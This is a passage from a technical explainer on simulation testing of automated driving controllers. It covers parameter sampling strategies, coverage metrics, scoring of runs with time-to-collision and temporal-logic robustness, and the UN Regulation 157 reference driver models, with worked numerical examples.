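A tester can also state constraints and discard the combinations that violate them. An example in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) has 36 possible combinations, of which 34 are valid. With moving vehicles, the constraints can be hard to check by eye. In *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes*, Putze, de Graaff and colleagues (2026) used a constraint solver to search for eight-second scenarios in which two cars overtake each other in turn. It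 found none, because the manoeuvre does not fit into eight seconds within the limits on speed and acceleration.

With enough recorded data, engineers can fit the dependence itself. A copula is a function that describes how parameters vary together, separately from how each varies alone. For two parameters, the joint probability density is

f(x₁, x₂) = f₁(x₁) · f₂(x₂) · c(u₁, u₂)

where f₁ and f₂ are the separate densities, and u₁ and u₂ are the positions of the two values within their own distributions, from 0 to 1. If the parameters are independent, the copula density c equals 1 everywhere. Where c is above 1, the combination is more common than independence would imply.

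The shape of the copula also affects how closely the samples match real data. Reichenbächer and colleagues compared a simple Gaussian copula with two more flexible models that allow several clusters. In one of their two scenarios, the distance between the samples and the real data was 11.8 for the simple copula and about 1.7 for each of the flexible models. In the second scenario, the simple copula produced too many cases that combined high speed with a long headway.

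A fitted distribution rarely generates uncommon combinations of parameter values, which is a drawback when the aim is to find faults. A tester should instead remove the impossible combinations and keep the rare ones. How often each combination occurs on the road matters later, when estimating a crash rate.

### The cost of a full grid

A full grid tests every combination of the chosen values. The number of runs is the product of the number of values for each parameter, so ten values for each of n parameters make 10ⁿ runs. Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, report 20 to 25 seconds of computing for a 30-second scenario in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. At 22.5 seconds per run, the cost grows as follows:

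| Parameters, with ten values each | Runs | Computing time, one run at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Ego speed and gap | 100 | 38 minutes |
| Also the lead vehicle's speed | 1,000 | 6 hours |
| Also its braking | 10,000 | 2.6 days |
| Also friction | 100,000 | 26 days |
| Also the ego vehicle's delay | 1,000,000 | 260 days |

Running 100 simulations in parallel would cut the last figure to less than three days, but adding two parameters would cancel the gain. A finer grid would have a similar effect, since doubling the number of values for each of the six parameters would multiply the number of runs by 64.

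A grid is easy to plot, and neighbouring runs differ in only one setting, so an engineer can see which setting made the difference between a pass and a crash. Its main weakness is that it repeats the same few values. The million runs in the last row contain only ten different ego speeds.

### A fault between the grid points

Suppose a software error makes the controller brake too weakly when the ego vehicle starts braking at between 22 and 24 m/s. The tester uses a grid with starting speeds of 10, 20 and 30 m/s, and the ego vehicle holds its speed until the lead vehicle brakes. It therefore never starts braking at a speed that triggers the error, and every run can pass. Adding more gaps, braking rates or road surfaces to the grid does not expose the error, even with a million runs.

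A somewhat finer grid of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 m/s would also miss the band. Steps of 2 m/s would include a speed inside it, but they require 11 speeds instead of three, and so almost four times as many runs.

The example works only if the error depends on the speed at which braking begins. If the brakes were weak whenever the car's current speed was in the band, a car stopping from 30 m/s would pass through the band too. Braking at 3 m/s² instead of 6 between 24 and 22 m/s would add 7.7 m to the stopping distance. The run might still end without a crash, but a record of the car's deceleration would show the fault.

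### Random sampling

Random sampling draws a new value for every parameter in every run. If the starting speed is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 30 m/s, each run has a 10% chance of falling in the 2 m/s-wide faulty band. The probability that n runs all miss the band is 0.9ⁿ, which first drops below 1% at n = 44. If every run in the band fails, 44 random runs find the fault with 99% probability, however many other parameters vary.

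Weak braking may cause a crash only when the gap is also short, so some runs in the band may pass. If only one in five fails, the chance of finding the fault falls from 10% to 2% per run, and the tester needs 228 runs for the same 99% chance of finding it at least once.

Random points also cluster in some places and leave holes in others. *Surrogate-based optimisation of process systems to recover resources from wastewater* (2023) compares ways of placing 64 points in the same space, a problem that does not depend on what the parameters describe. A grid covers the space most evenly, followed by Sobol sampling, Latin hypercube sampling and random sampling. Sobol sampling follows a fixed number sequence designed to fill gaps.

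### Latin hypercube sampling

Latin hypercube sampling lets the tester choose any number of runs while spreading each parameter's values across its range. For N runs, the tester divides the range of every parameter into N equal intervals and draws one value from each. The tester then shuffles each parameter's values and combines them into runs, so the first run might have a speed from the seventh interval and a gap from the second. According to *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, the method can improve coverage when the sample is small.

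Dividing the speed range into 20 equal intervals and starting one run in each guarantees that at least one run starts in the faulty speed band. Each interval is 1 m/s wide, so the 2 m/s band must contain at least one whole interval wherever it lies. Twenty purely random runs would all miss the band about 12% of the time.

Latin hypercube sampling guarantees coverage of each parameter's range, but not of every combination of parameters. If a crash requires both a speed from 22 to 24 m/s and a gap in the shortest fifth of its range, the random pairing of values determines whether any run combines them. A sample of 20 runs could pair every speed in that band with a longer gap.

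### Combinatorial sampling

Combinatorial sampling deals with combinations directly. The tester picks a few values for each parameter and looks for a small set of runs in which every pair of values occurs at least once. With two speeds, two gaps and two road surfaces, a full grid has eight runs, but four are enough for every pair:

| Run | Speed | Gap | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Long | Dry |
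| 2 | Low | Short | Wet |
| 3 | High | Long | Wet |
| 4 | High | Short | Dry |

The tests include every pair of high speed, a short gap and a wet road, but not the most dangerous case, which has all three. To be sure of including it, the tester has to cover every triple, which in this small example means running the full grid.

The reduction in runs is much larger with more parameters. Six parameters with ten values each form 15 pairs of parameters, and each pair has 100 combinations of values, for a total of 1,500. One run covers 15 of these combinations, so covering them all takes at least 100 runs. Covering every triple takes at least 1,000 runs, still a thousandth of the full grid. The actual numbers are usually somewhat higher because some combinations have to be repeated across runs. Tools such as ACTS and PICT construct the sets of runs automatically.

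Like the grid, combinatorial sampling tests only the values that the tester picked, so it can miss faults between them. If the speeds are 10, 20 and 30 m/s, covering every triple will not find the fault at 22 to 24 m/s. One solution is to combine intervals instead of single values and draw a random value from each chosen interval for each run.

All of these patterns can be set before the first run. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* classifies them as naive search, in contrast to guided search, which uses earlier results to determine what to run next.

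### Measuring coverage

A coverage figure is meant to show how much of the parameter space the runs have reached, regardless of whether the controller passed or crashed.

The simplest coverage measures divide each parameter's range into bins and count the bins that contain a run. Chandra Shekar and Arab use one in their study of emergency manoeuvres. Their five parameters are the ego vehicle's speed (7 bins), the speed of a pedestrian or cyclist (5), the angle of approach (8), the initial distance (9) and the time when the person appears (6). They calculate the fraction of bins tested for each parameter, and their Scenario Coverage Index is the average of the five fractions. Their 1,024 runs reached every bin and scored 1.0, which they describe as 100% coverage of the parameter space.

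That description overstates the coverage. The bins allow 7 × 5 × 8 × 9 × 6 = 15,120 combinations, so the 1,024 runs covered at most 7% of them. Nine well-chosen runs would also score 1.0, because no parameter has more than nine bins. Chandra Shekar and Arab's second measure counts only high-risk combinations, such as a high speed with little time to collision, and their runs tested 87% of those.

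Counting pairs of bins gives a stricter measure of coverage. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging whether a set of simulated tests is adequate, combines single-bin and pairwise coverage, on the grounds that driving failures often come from interactions between context and behaviour. Chandra Shekar and Arab's parameters have 485 pairs of bins, and each run covers ten, so the nine runs that score 1.0 on their index would cover at most 90 pairs, or 19%.

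Arab and colleagues require a minimum number of tests for every combination of bins on a chosen list, tests at the edges of each bin where feasible, and tests that include every pair or triple of values of the influential parameters. They also require tests for each way the system could malfunction. Their method reaches 100% parameter-space coverage, while the traditional methods in their comparison reach 1% or less. Such a figure still depends on the bins. With speed bins of 10 to 20 and 20 to 30 m/s, the edge tests would be at 10, 20 and 30 m/s, and a single run at 29 m/s would count as a test of the upper bin. All of these tests could miss the fault at 22 to 24 m/s.

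Putze and colleagues measure how different the scenarios are from one another instead of using bins. They compute a distance between each pair of scenarios from the positions, speeds and accelerations of all vehicles over time, then combine the distances into one score. They also list six properties that a good score should have, including that it should not rise when an exact copy of an existing scenario is added.

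The average distance, the most obvious score, fails that test. In their counterexample, three scenarios lie at a distance of 1 from each other and a fourth lies 100 from all three, so the average distance is 50.5. Adding a copy of the fourth raises it to 60.3, although the set contains nothing new. In their experiments, the average distance also ranked one sampling method well above the rest, although that method produced many tight clusters of similar scenarios, far apart from each other.

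Averaging each scenario's distance to its nearest neighbour solves the problem of copies, but it penalises them heavily. In the same example, the copy cuts the score from 25.75 to 0.6. None of the four scores that Putze and colleagues studied reliably distinguishes diversity from coverage. If four scenarios form the corners of a square, adding one in the centre lowers every score, even when the square is the whole space and the centre was its largest untested area. Putze and colleagues advise against using such a score to choose the scenarios, because a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target.

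None of these figures reflects what the tester held constant. If every run takes place on a straight road, the tests include no curves, even with full coverage of speeds and gaps. Adding road layouts takes a lot of testing, and *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) notes that covering the rare ones on a map often takes a very large number of tests.

A run can also fill a bin without testing the rule in question. For example, if the car stays behind a bicycle, the run provides no evidence about a rule on keeping a safe distance while overtaking bicycles, but a bin-based index still counts the run. *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief et al., 2026) therefore generates tests from the conditions under which a rule applies, and counts the distinct ways those conditions can arise. The method matched the coverage of the best alternative with a sixth of the simulations.

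Another approach is to count types of conflict. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of 95 types from a large US study of everyday driving, including head-on approaches, turns across another vehicle's path and cars leaving the road. Only 17 of the 95 are rear-end conflicts, so even a complete sweep of scenarios with a braking lead vehicle would leave most of the list untested.

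There is no agreed level of sufficient coverage. Mühlenstädt and Bause call the lack of a systematic way to set meaningful coverage an open challenge for combinatorial testing and for methods that divide parameters into classes. Practitioners who took part in *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving-system testing in industry, also struggled to define coverage targets and to judge how much coverage they could achieve.

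## Running the tests and scoring each one

The simulator runs each concrete scenario separately. The example controller holds its speed for 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s², which is simple enough to calculate by hand. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 20 m/s, 20 m apart, when the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s².

### One run, step by step

The simulator places the vehicles and sets their speeds. It then repeats a short loop, in this case once for every 0.1 seconds of simulated time:

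1. The controller receives the current state and returns an acceleration. This is zero for the first 0.5 seconds and −6 m/s² after that. A script gives the lead vehicle −8 m/s² from the start.
2. The vehicle model calculates where each vehicle will be 0.1 seconds later, and how fast it will be going. After one step the lead vehicle has slowed to 19.2 m/s and the gap is 19.96 m.
3. The test program checks the invariant. With the threshold that Li and colleagues use, the gap must be at least 0.1 m.
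4. The run ends if the vehicles have collided, if both have stopped, or if the time limit has passed. Otherwise the loop starts again.

| Time | Ego vehicle's speed | Lead vehicle's speed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 20.0 m |
| 0.5 s | 20 m/s | 16 m/s | 19.0 m |
| 1.5 s | 14 m/s | 8 m/s | 14.0 m |
| 2.5 s | 8 m/s | 0 m/s | 7.0 m |
| 3.0 s | 5 m/s | 0 m/s | 3.75 m |
| 3.8 s | 0 m/s | 0 m/s | 1.7 m |

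The vehicle model in this example is a few lines of arithmetic, but an industrial one is much larger. In *Test Case Generation for Drivability Requirements of an Automotive Cruise Controller*, Formica, Pantelic and colleagues (2023) used a vehicle model of 1,125 blocks in the engineering program Simulink, which included data on the motor and tyres. Their finished controller had only 322 blocks.

One reason to stop a run at a collision is that the simulation becomes unreliable afterwards. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021), repeated runs diverged after a crash, and five seconds later the divergence had spread to a car that hadn't been involved. A run can also stop early once a collision is no longer possible. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and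 colleagues end nearly all their tests at one of these two points.

### How a run can miss a violation

If a run ends too early, it can pass even though the vehicles would have crashed. If the same run starts with a gap of 18 m, slightly less than the 18.3 m needed to avoid a collision, the vehicles are still 1.75 m apart after three seconds, so the run would pass with a three-second limit. Half a second later, the ego vehicle hits the stationary lead vehicle at 2 m/s. The limit should be longer than the longest stopping time in the sweep, which for this controller is 5.5 seconds from 30 m/s.

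Some requirements need longer runs to judge. The cruise controller that Formica and colleagues built had to be within 3 km/h of a new target speed 30 seconds after the target changed, so a 20-second run could not show whether it met that requirement. One of their 21 versions included a fix for large overshoots after long run times, which short tests could easily miss.

The simulator approximates continuous motion in time steps, and steps that are too long can hide crashes. Suppose that when a car brakes, the simulator lowers its speed first, then moves it at that lower speed for the whole step. With steps of 0.1 seconds, this shortens a stop from 20 m/s by about 1 m. The example controller needs 43.3 m to stop for a stationary car, but only 42.3 m in this simulator. A run that starts 43 m away therefore passes, although the real vehicle would hit the car at about 2 m/s. With steps of 0.01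 seconds, the error falls to 0.1 m and the simulator shows the crash. When both vehicles brake from the same speed, their errors largely cancel, so a tester who checked the simulator only on such runs would miss the problem.

Long steps also distort the controller's timing. If the controller can act only every 0.2 seconds, a response time of 0.5 seconds may become 0.6, which adds 2 m to the gap it needs at 20 m/s.

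A violation can also begin and end between two checks. If the lead vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² and the vehicles start 1.45 m apart, they touch after about 1.3 seconds, and their calculated positions overlap for less than half a second. The gap is 0.2 m at both one second and two seconds, so a program that checks once a second misses the collision. *A flexible architecture for modeling and simulation of diffusional association* (2010) describes the same problem with simulated particles. Its simulator missed fewer collisions when it shortened the time step as two particles approached each other.

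The collision detector may be faulty. *ICSFuzz* (2024) is a method for finding crashes that the detectors in driving simulators miss. An engineer can also check for collisions by calculating the gap between the vehicles from their positions. To test the time step, the engineer can halve it and repeat a few runs that only just passed. If their scores change noticeably, the step is too long.

### An unsafe start or an unsafe response

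If the vehicles start 10 m apart at 20 m/s and the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², the example controller crashes even though it responds and brakes as designed, because it needs a gap of 18.3 m. If they start 25 m apart, the controller has enough room but crashes because it brakes at only 3 m/s². The two runs look the same if the tester records only "collision", but only the second requires an engineer to fix the software.

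A tester can separate these cases by checking the gap against the required distance once before the controller acts, then judging the response separately. The result of the check depends on how hard the lead vehicle is assumed to brake. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) subtracts a required distance from the actual gap. That distance is based on the lead vehicle braking at 4.5 m/s² and is never less than 2 m. With the example controller's response time and braking, it is only 2 m when both vehicles are travelling at 20 m/s. A 10 m start would therefore count as safe, and a tester would wrongly blame the controller for crashing when the lead vehicle braked at 8 m/s². The braking rate assumed in the check should be at least as high as the highest in the sweep.

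A state can also become unsafe during a run, for example when another car cuts in. Svenson, of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes a method that checks at each moment of a recorded trajectory whether a collision is already unavoidable. The ego vehicle may also be in a crash it did not cause. Under the specifications in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios*, a collision does not count against the ego vehicle if a vehicle travelling in the same direction hits it from behind.

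Sometimes the test is broken. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, tested seven driving systems in CARLA. In one scenario, a vending machine at the roadside tipped over as soon as the simulator placed it. In another, oncoming cars that started 0.45 seconds apart crashed into each other before the ego vehicle arrived. Bulat and colleagues excluded both scenarios from every score.

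### Comparing the scores

Most scores are calculated from values at each time step. *A taxonomy for quality in simulation-based development and testing* (2021) describes a sweep of three settings at an intersection, with 600 combinations, and first calculates four metrics at every step of a run. A tester who saves these values can apply a new score later without repeating the simulation.

The choice of score can change which run looks more dangerous. In the table below, both vehicles start at 20 m/s and the example controller drives the ego vehicle.

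| Score | Lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², starting gap 20 m | Lead vehicle brakes at 4 m/s², starting gap 3.2 m |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | No | No |
| Smallest separation | 1.7 m | 1.7 m |
| Smallest time to collision | 0.75 s | 1.35 s |
| Largest shortfall from the RSS distance | 46.5 m | 58.6 m |

A score that records only whether a collision happened is the easiest to interpret, but it doesn't show near misses. *Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric for Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) compared two simulated drivers over 12,000 seconds of traffic. One had a headway setting of 2 seconds, and the other, much more aggressive, had a setting of 0.1 seconds. Neither crashed, but the aggressive driver spent 111.6 seconds in states the metric classed as unsafe, compared with 96.4 seconds for the other.

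The smallest separation measures how close the cars came, but not how fast they were moving. It was 1.7 m in both runs, but at that distance the cars were stationary in the hard-braking run and travelling at 14 m/s in the gentle-braking run.

Time to collision accounts for closing speed. The definition used by Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, assumes that both vehicles keep their current speeds, so the measure is a poor guide when the lead vehicle is braking. In the run where the vehicles start 18 m apart, the time to collision is 4.25 seconds when the ego vehicle begins to brake, but they collide three seconds later. Time to collision also becomes infinite when the speeds match, so it gives no warning in the gentle-braking run when the vehicles are closest.

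The gentle-braking run scores worse on required distance. This makes sense, since the ego vehicle avoided a crash only because the lead vehicle braked gently. If the lead vehicle had braked at 6 m/s², the ego vehicle would have needed 10 m. The drawback is that both runs fall far short of the RSS distance from the first step, although neither ends in a crash.

If the vehicles collide, the smallest separation is zero however bad the crash is, so the closing speed at impact is the more useful score. At 30 m/s with the lead vehicle braking at 8 m/s², starting gaps of 10, 20 and 30 m lead to impacts at 7.2, 9.6 and 6.7 m/s. The 20 m start is worse than the 10 m start because the lead vehicle has longer to slow down before the ego vehicle reaches it. From 30 m, the lead vehicle has stopped by the time of impact and the ego vehicle has had time to lose most of its speed.

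### A signed margin for timed requirements

A driving test usually has several requirements, some that apply at every moment and others that need to be met only once. The Autoware Foundation's *Overtake the stopping or low velocity vehicle*, a test description for its driving software, requires the ego vehicle to pass a parked or slow car and reach its destination. The ego vehicle must also avoid collisions and keep its braking within a limit "at all times".

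Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such requirements. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, uses two of the logic's operators. "Always" means a condition holds at every moment in an interval, and "eventually" means it holds at least once in the interval.

A program can evaluate the formula as true or false, or calculate its robustness, a signed margin that is positive when the run meets the requirement and negative when it doesn't. For the requirement that the gap must always be at least d, the robustness is

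ρ = min over t of (gap(t) − d)

In the run with a starting separation of 20 m, the smallest gap is 1.67 m. With d = 0.1 m, the controller met the requirement by a margin of ρ = 1.57 m.

The same method works for other quantities. In an example from *FixDrive* (2025), speed must always stay below 60 km/h, so the margin at each step is 60 minus the speed. A car that peaks at 64 km/h therefore has a robustness of −4 km/h. The required value can also change during the run. *SanDRA* (2025) expresses the German rule on following distance as a requirement that the gap exceed a safe distance, which is calculated from both vehicles' current speeds and the ego vehicle's reaction time.

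For an "eventually" requirement, the program takes the largest margin in the interval instead of the smallest. When a run has to meet two requirements, the program takes the smaller of their values. This comparison can be misleading if one value is in metres and the other in m/s², so the tester should first put them on a common scale, for example by dividing each margin by its limit.

Requirements can also conflict. Formica and colleagues limit braking to 3.5 m/s² for comfort. The example controller would exceed that limit by 2.5 m/s² in every emergency stop, even when hard braking was the only way to avoid a crash. A combined score that included the limit would need an exception for emergencies.

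The robustness of an "always" requirement is the worst value in the run, so it doesn't reflect anything else that happened. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) shows this in a scenario where a car leaves its lane to let an ambulance pass. The standard robustness of the lane-keeping rule stayed negative after the car left, so it did not distinguish a prompt return from a slow one. One of the alternatives tested, which also accounts for time, made the car return quickly.

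### A small sweep worked in full

A tester can sweep the example controller over three speeds, the same for both vehicles, and three braking rates for the lead vehicle. For each of these nine cases, the tester can calculate the exact gap that the controller must exceed. The table compares that gap with the results of simulated runs at separations of 10, 20, 30 and 40 m.

| Speed | Lead vehicle's braking | Smallest safe gap | Run at 10 m | Run at 20 m | Run at 30 m | Run at 40 m |
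|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 4 m/s² | 1.5 m | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 10 m/s | 6 m/s² | 5.0 m | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 10 m/s | 8 m/s² | 7.1 m | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 20 m/s | 4 m/s² | 1.5 m | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 20 m/s | 6 m/s² | 10.0 m | Touch | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 20 m/s | 8 m/s² | 18.3 m | Crash | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 30 m/s | 4 m/s² | 1.5 m | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
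| 30 m/s | 6 m/s² | 15.0 m | Crash | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 30 m/s | 8 m/s² | 33.8 m | Crash | Crash | Crash | Pass |

The exact gap depends on how hard the lead vehicle brakes. When it brakes at 4 m/s², the speeds match after 1.5 seconds whatever the initial speed, so the gap is always 1.5 m. At 6 m/s², both vehicles brake equally hard, so the gap is the distance the ego vehicle covers in its half-second response time. At 8 m/s², the gap also includes the difference between the two braking distances, which grows with the square of the speed.

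The grid results don't show much of this pattern. All the runs at 10 m/s pass, so the grid shows no boundary between passing and failing at that speed, even though the controller would crash from 5 m if the lead vehicle braked at 8 m/s². At 20 m/s, the shortest passing separation is 20 m whether the lead vehicle brakes at 6 or 8 m/s², but the exact gaps needed are 10 and 18.3 m, respectively. In the run where the vehicles just touch, rounding in the simulator could decide whether a collision detector registers contact. With a threshold of 0.1 m, the run clearly fails.

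Each row gives the longest separation that failed and the shortest that passed. At 30 m/s with the lead vehicle braking at 8 m/s², these are 30 m and 40 m, so the edge lies between them. Bulat and colleagues report some of their results the same way. In their test of driving between two parked cars, CARLA's rule-based expert driver would not drive through a 3.02 m gap but passed cleanly through a 3.26 m one, and they give the midpoint, 3.14 m, as its boundary. A midpoint is useful for comparing driving systems, but it is not a safe setting. At 20 m/s with the lead vehicle braking at 8 m/s², the limits are 10 m and 20 m, and the controller would crash at their midpoint, 15 m.

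The overall pass rate is even less informative, because it depends on which runs are included. Thirty of the 36 runs pass (83%), and adding separations of 50 and 60 m would raise the rate to 89%.

Recording the smallest separation in each run gives much more information than recording a pass or fail. In the 20 m/s run that starts 20 m behind a lead vehicle braking at 8 m/s², the smallest separation is 1.7 m. This one passing run therefore puts the exact edge between passing and failing at a starting separation of 20 − 1.7 = 18.3 m. The nine runs that start at 40 m all pass, but they would give all nine edges in the same way. This works because the example controller brakes identically whatever the gap. A controller that brakes harder when it is closer needs more runs.

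### Scoring more complex manoeuvres

*Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (2021), an early study, applied this kind of check to overtaking. It turned rules from the UK Highway Code into assertions, which are logical conditions that a computer can check in simulation or on a real vehicle. The study stored the driving data in a geographic database and used queries to find violations. It measured mission performance as well as safety.

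Some rules, such as a speed limit, can be translated directly into an assertion, but others need a physical model first. "Enough room to overtake", for example, has to become a distance. Suppose a car travelling at 25 m/s has to gain 40 m on a car travelling at 20 m/s. Overtaking takes 8 seconds. In that time the overtaking car and an oncoming car at 25 m/s each cover 200 m, so the road must be clear for at least 400 m. An assertion could then fail any overtaking manoeuvre that begins with less clear road than that.

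Recent studies also score how a vehicle avoids a crash. Liu and colleagues ran Autoware through each test case three times and failed the case if any run ended in a collision. They also placed each run's behaviour in one of five categories, from aggressive to ultra-conservative, which captured behaviour that the collision score missed. Autoware never crashed in the 36 cut-in cases, but it overreacted 81% of the time. It also passed all 40 car-following cases, but its behaviour was ultra-conservative every time the lead vehicle slowed down.

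A combined score can rank a system that crashes above one that stops. The usual CARLA driving score multiplies the share of the route that a vehicle completes by a penalty for collisions and other infractions. Bulat and colleagues narrowed the gap between two parked cars until it was too small to drive through. At those widths, a system called SimLingo never stopped and hit the cars every time, yet it averaged 52.2 points. The systems that always stopped averaged 37.8 to 40.6. Another system that never stopped averaged 36.1, so driving on did not always score higher than stopping.

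Bulat and colleagues measured each gap before the test and labelled it passable or blocked. Their score, decision accuracy, averages the share of passable runs that the vehicle completes without contact and the share of blocked runs in which it stops. A vehicle that always stops gets 0.5. They applied the same score to left turns across oncoming traffic, where the correct decision is sometimes to wait. Across these tests, BridgeDrive had a respectable driving score of 71.8 but the lowest decision accuracy of any system, 0.26.

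## Separating avoidable from unavoidable collisions

Another car can cut in so close that no controller could brake in time. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 60 km/h when a car doing 20 km/h moves across in front of it. The gap closes at 11.1 m/s. Even if the ego vehicle braked at 6 m/s² with no delay, the gap would shrink by 10.3 m before it slowed to the other car's speed, so braking cannot prevent a crash if the gap starts out shorter than that.

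If a tester counts unavoidable collisions as failures, every controller fails the sweep. Deleting them by hand risks removing a genuine fault too. The physical limit isn't a useful dividing line either, since every real controller has some delay and would also crash from 11 m.

### Using a simulated driver as the standard

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) says that an automated lane keeping system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To determine which collisions are preventable, Annex 3 uses a reference driver model, which simulates a competent and careful human driver. The tester runs the same concrete scenario with the model driving the ego vehicle. The scenario is preventable if the model avoids the collision, in which case the system should avoid the collision too, and unpreventable if the model crashes.

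The word "foreseeable" limits which parameter values belong in the sweep. De Gelder and Op den Camp note that parameter ranges help set these limits, citing their earlier paper, *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023).

The regulation justifies this approach only briefly. A lane keeping system must be free of "unreasonable risks" to its occupants and other road users, and the annex uses a competent and careful driver as the standard for what is reasonable. Kristiansson (2022) gives a fuller argument in *Method development for evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology. No automated system can avoid every crash, but if one avoids crashes, completes trips and follows the rules better than an attentive human driver, its makers can argue that it is safe.

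The human standard is a minimum, and under the annex lane keeping systems should avoid some collisions that a person could not. Even when a crash is unavoidable, the regulation forbids the system to switch off or change its strategy unreasonably. The approval authority must include any such scenarios in its track tests, although the manufacturer may be allowed to cover them with documents instead.

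### Model 1: fixed delays, then hard braking

The annex offers two driver models as guidance. Neither of them steers. In a cut-in, the driver in model 1 goes through four steps:

1. The driver ignores the other car until its centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane. Any smaller movement counts as normal wandering.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before braking starts.
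4. If the time to collision is below 2 seconds, the driver brakes, taking 0.6 seconds to reach 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². Otherwise the driver waits until it falls below 2 seconds.

Full braking therefore starts at least 1.75 seconds after the other car's first suspicious movement. At 60 km/h, the ego vehicle travels about 29 m in that time.

The other two scenarios use the same delays with different triggers. When the lead vehicle brakes, the 0.4-second delay begins once it is decelerating at more than 5 m/s². In a cut-out, the delay begins when the lead vehicle leaves the 0.375 m zone.

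Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) point out in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* that the regulation gives no source for these values. They refer readers to a document from the Japanese car industry for some of the background.

### Model 2: braking in proportion to the risk

Model 2 is the Fuzzy Safety Model, developed at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "this gap is unsafe" can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. That value determines how hard the model brakes.

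For a cut-in, the model first checks whether the two vehicles are on course to meet. The other car must be ahead, slower and moving towards the ego vehicle's path. It must also be due to reach that path before the ego vehicle has passed the car, plus a margin of a tenth of a second.

The model then compares the gap with two distances:

d_safe = 0.75·v + v²/(2·4) − u²/(2·7) + 2

d_unsafe = 0.75·v + v²/(2·6) − u²/(2·7)

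Here v is the ego vehicle's speed and u is the other vehicle's. Both formulas compare stopping distances, as the RSS formula does, but here the ego vehicle holds its speed during its 0.75-second reaction time. The other vehicle brakes at up to 7 m/s². The ego vehicle can stop with comfortable braking of 4 m/s² from the safe distance, but needs its maximum of 6 m/s² from the unsafe distance. The extra 2 m is the gap that should remain when both vehicles have stopped.

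Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and a car at 20 m/s starts to move across 50 m ahead. The safe distance is 18.75 + 78.1 − 28.6 + 2 = 70.3 m, and the unsafe distance is 18.75 + 52.1 − 28.6 = 42.3 m. The gap lies between them, so the model calculates how far it is from one to the other. This value is the proactive fuzzy surrogate safety metric, or PFS:

PFS = (d_safe + 2 − gap) / (d_safe − d_unsafe) = (70.3 + 2 − 50) / (70.3 − 42.3) = 0.80

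The formula includes the 2 m margin twice, so the model starts to brake gently at any gap below 72.3 m. At 50 m it brakes at 0.80 × 4, or about 3.2 m/s².

A second value, the critical fuzzy surrogate safety metric (CFS), covers emergencies. It measures whether the ego vehicle can slow to the other car's speed in time, assuming that speed stays constant. In this example, the CFS is zero when the gap is at least 6.9 m and reaches 1 at 5.8 m. As the gap shrinks between those distances, the braking rises from 4 to 6 m/s², and is about 4.9 m/s² at 6.4 m.

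The ego vehicle's safe distance shrinks as the vehicle slows, reaching 38.4 m at 20 m/s. The model therefore eases off the brakes, and the vehicle ends up a little over 40 m behind the other car.

In the same case, by contrast, Model 1 does nothing for the first 8 seconds, because the time to collision at 50 m is 10 seconds. It brakes hard once the gap is down to 10 m and ends up about 7 m behind the other car. Both models avoid the crash, so both classify the case as preventable.

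The example also shows that a slight sideways drift can make the Fuzzy Safety Model brake. If each car is 4.5 m long, the ego vehicle needs 11.8 seconds to pass the other one completely. With a sideways gap of 1.5 m, a drift of 13 cm per second puts them on a collision course. The model would brake at 3.2 m/s² even if the other car were only wandering within its own lane.

### One cut-in with different verdicts

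The models give different results when the gap is short. In the cut-in at the start of this section, suppose the other car moves sideways at 1.5 m/s from the centre of a lane 3.5 m wide. The table shows the shortest gap from which each driver avoids a crash, measured when that car starts to move across. The example controller is the one from the earlier sections, with a half-second response time.

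| Driver of the ego vehicle | Shortest starting gap without a crash |
|---|---|
| Braking at 6 m/s² with no delay | 10.3 m |
| Example controller | 15.8 m |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 21.2 m |
| Model 1 | 26.9 m |

Model 1 can brake harder than the Fuzzy Safety Model but needs more room because it starts braking later. The other car takes 0.25 seconds to leave the wandering zone, and the model's delays add 1.15 seconds. The gap closes by 15.6 m in those 1.4 seconds and by another 11.4 m during braking. The Fuzzy Safety Model reacts as soon as the other car starts to move, so the gap closes by only 8.3 m before braking starts.

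A slower controller that waited 1.2 seconds and then braked at 5 m/s² would hit the other car at about 4 m/s from a starting gap of 24 m. Model 1 also crashes from 24 m, so by that standard the collision is unpreventable and the controller is not at fault, but the Fuzzy Safety Model avoids the crash, so by that standard the controller has failed. From 20 m, the collision would count as unpreventable under both models.

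The main text of the regulation has a separate rule for cut-ins. If the other car keeps a constant speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision whenever

time to collision > Δv/(2·6) + 0.35 s

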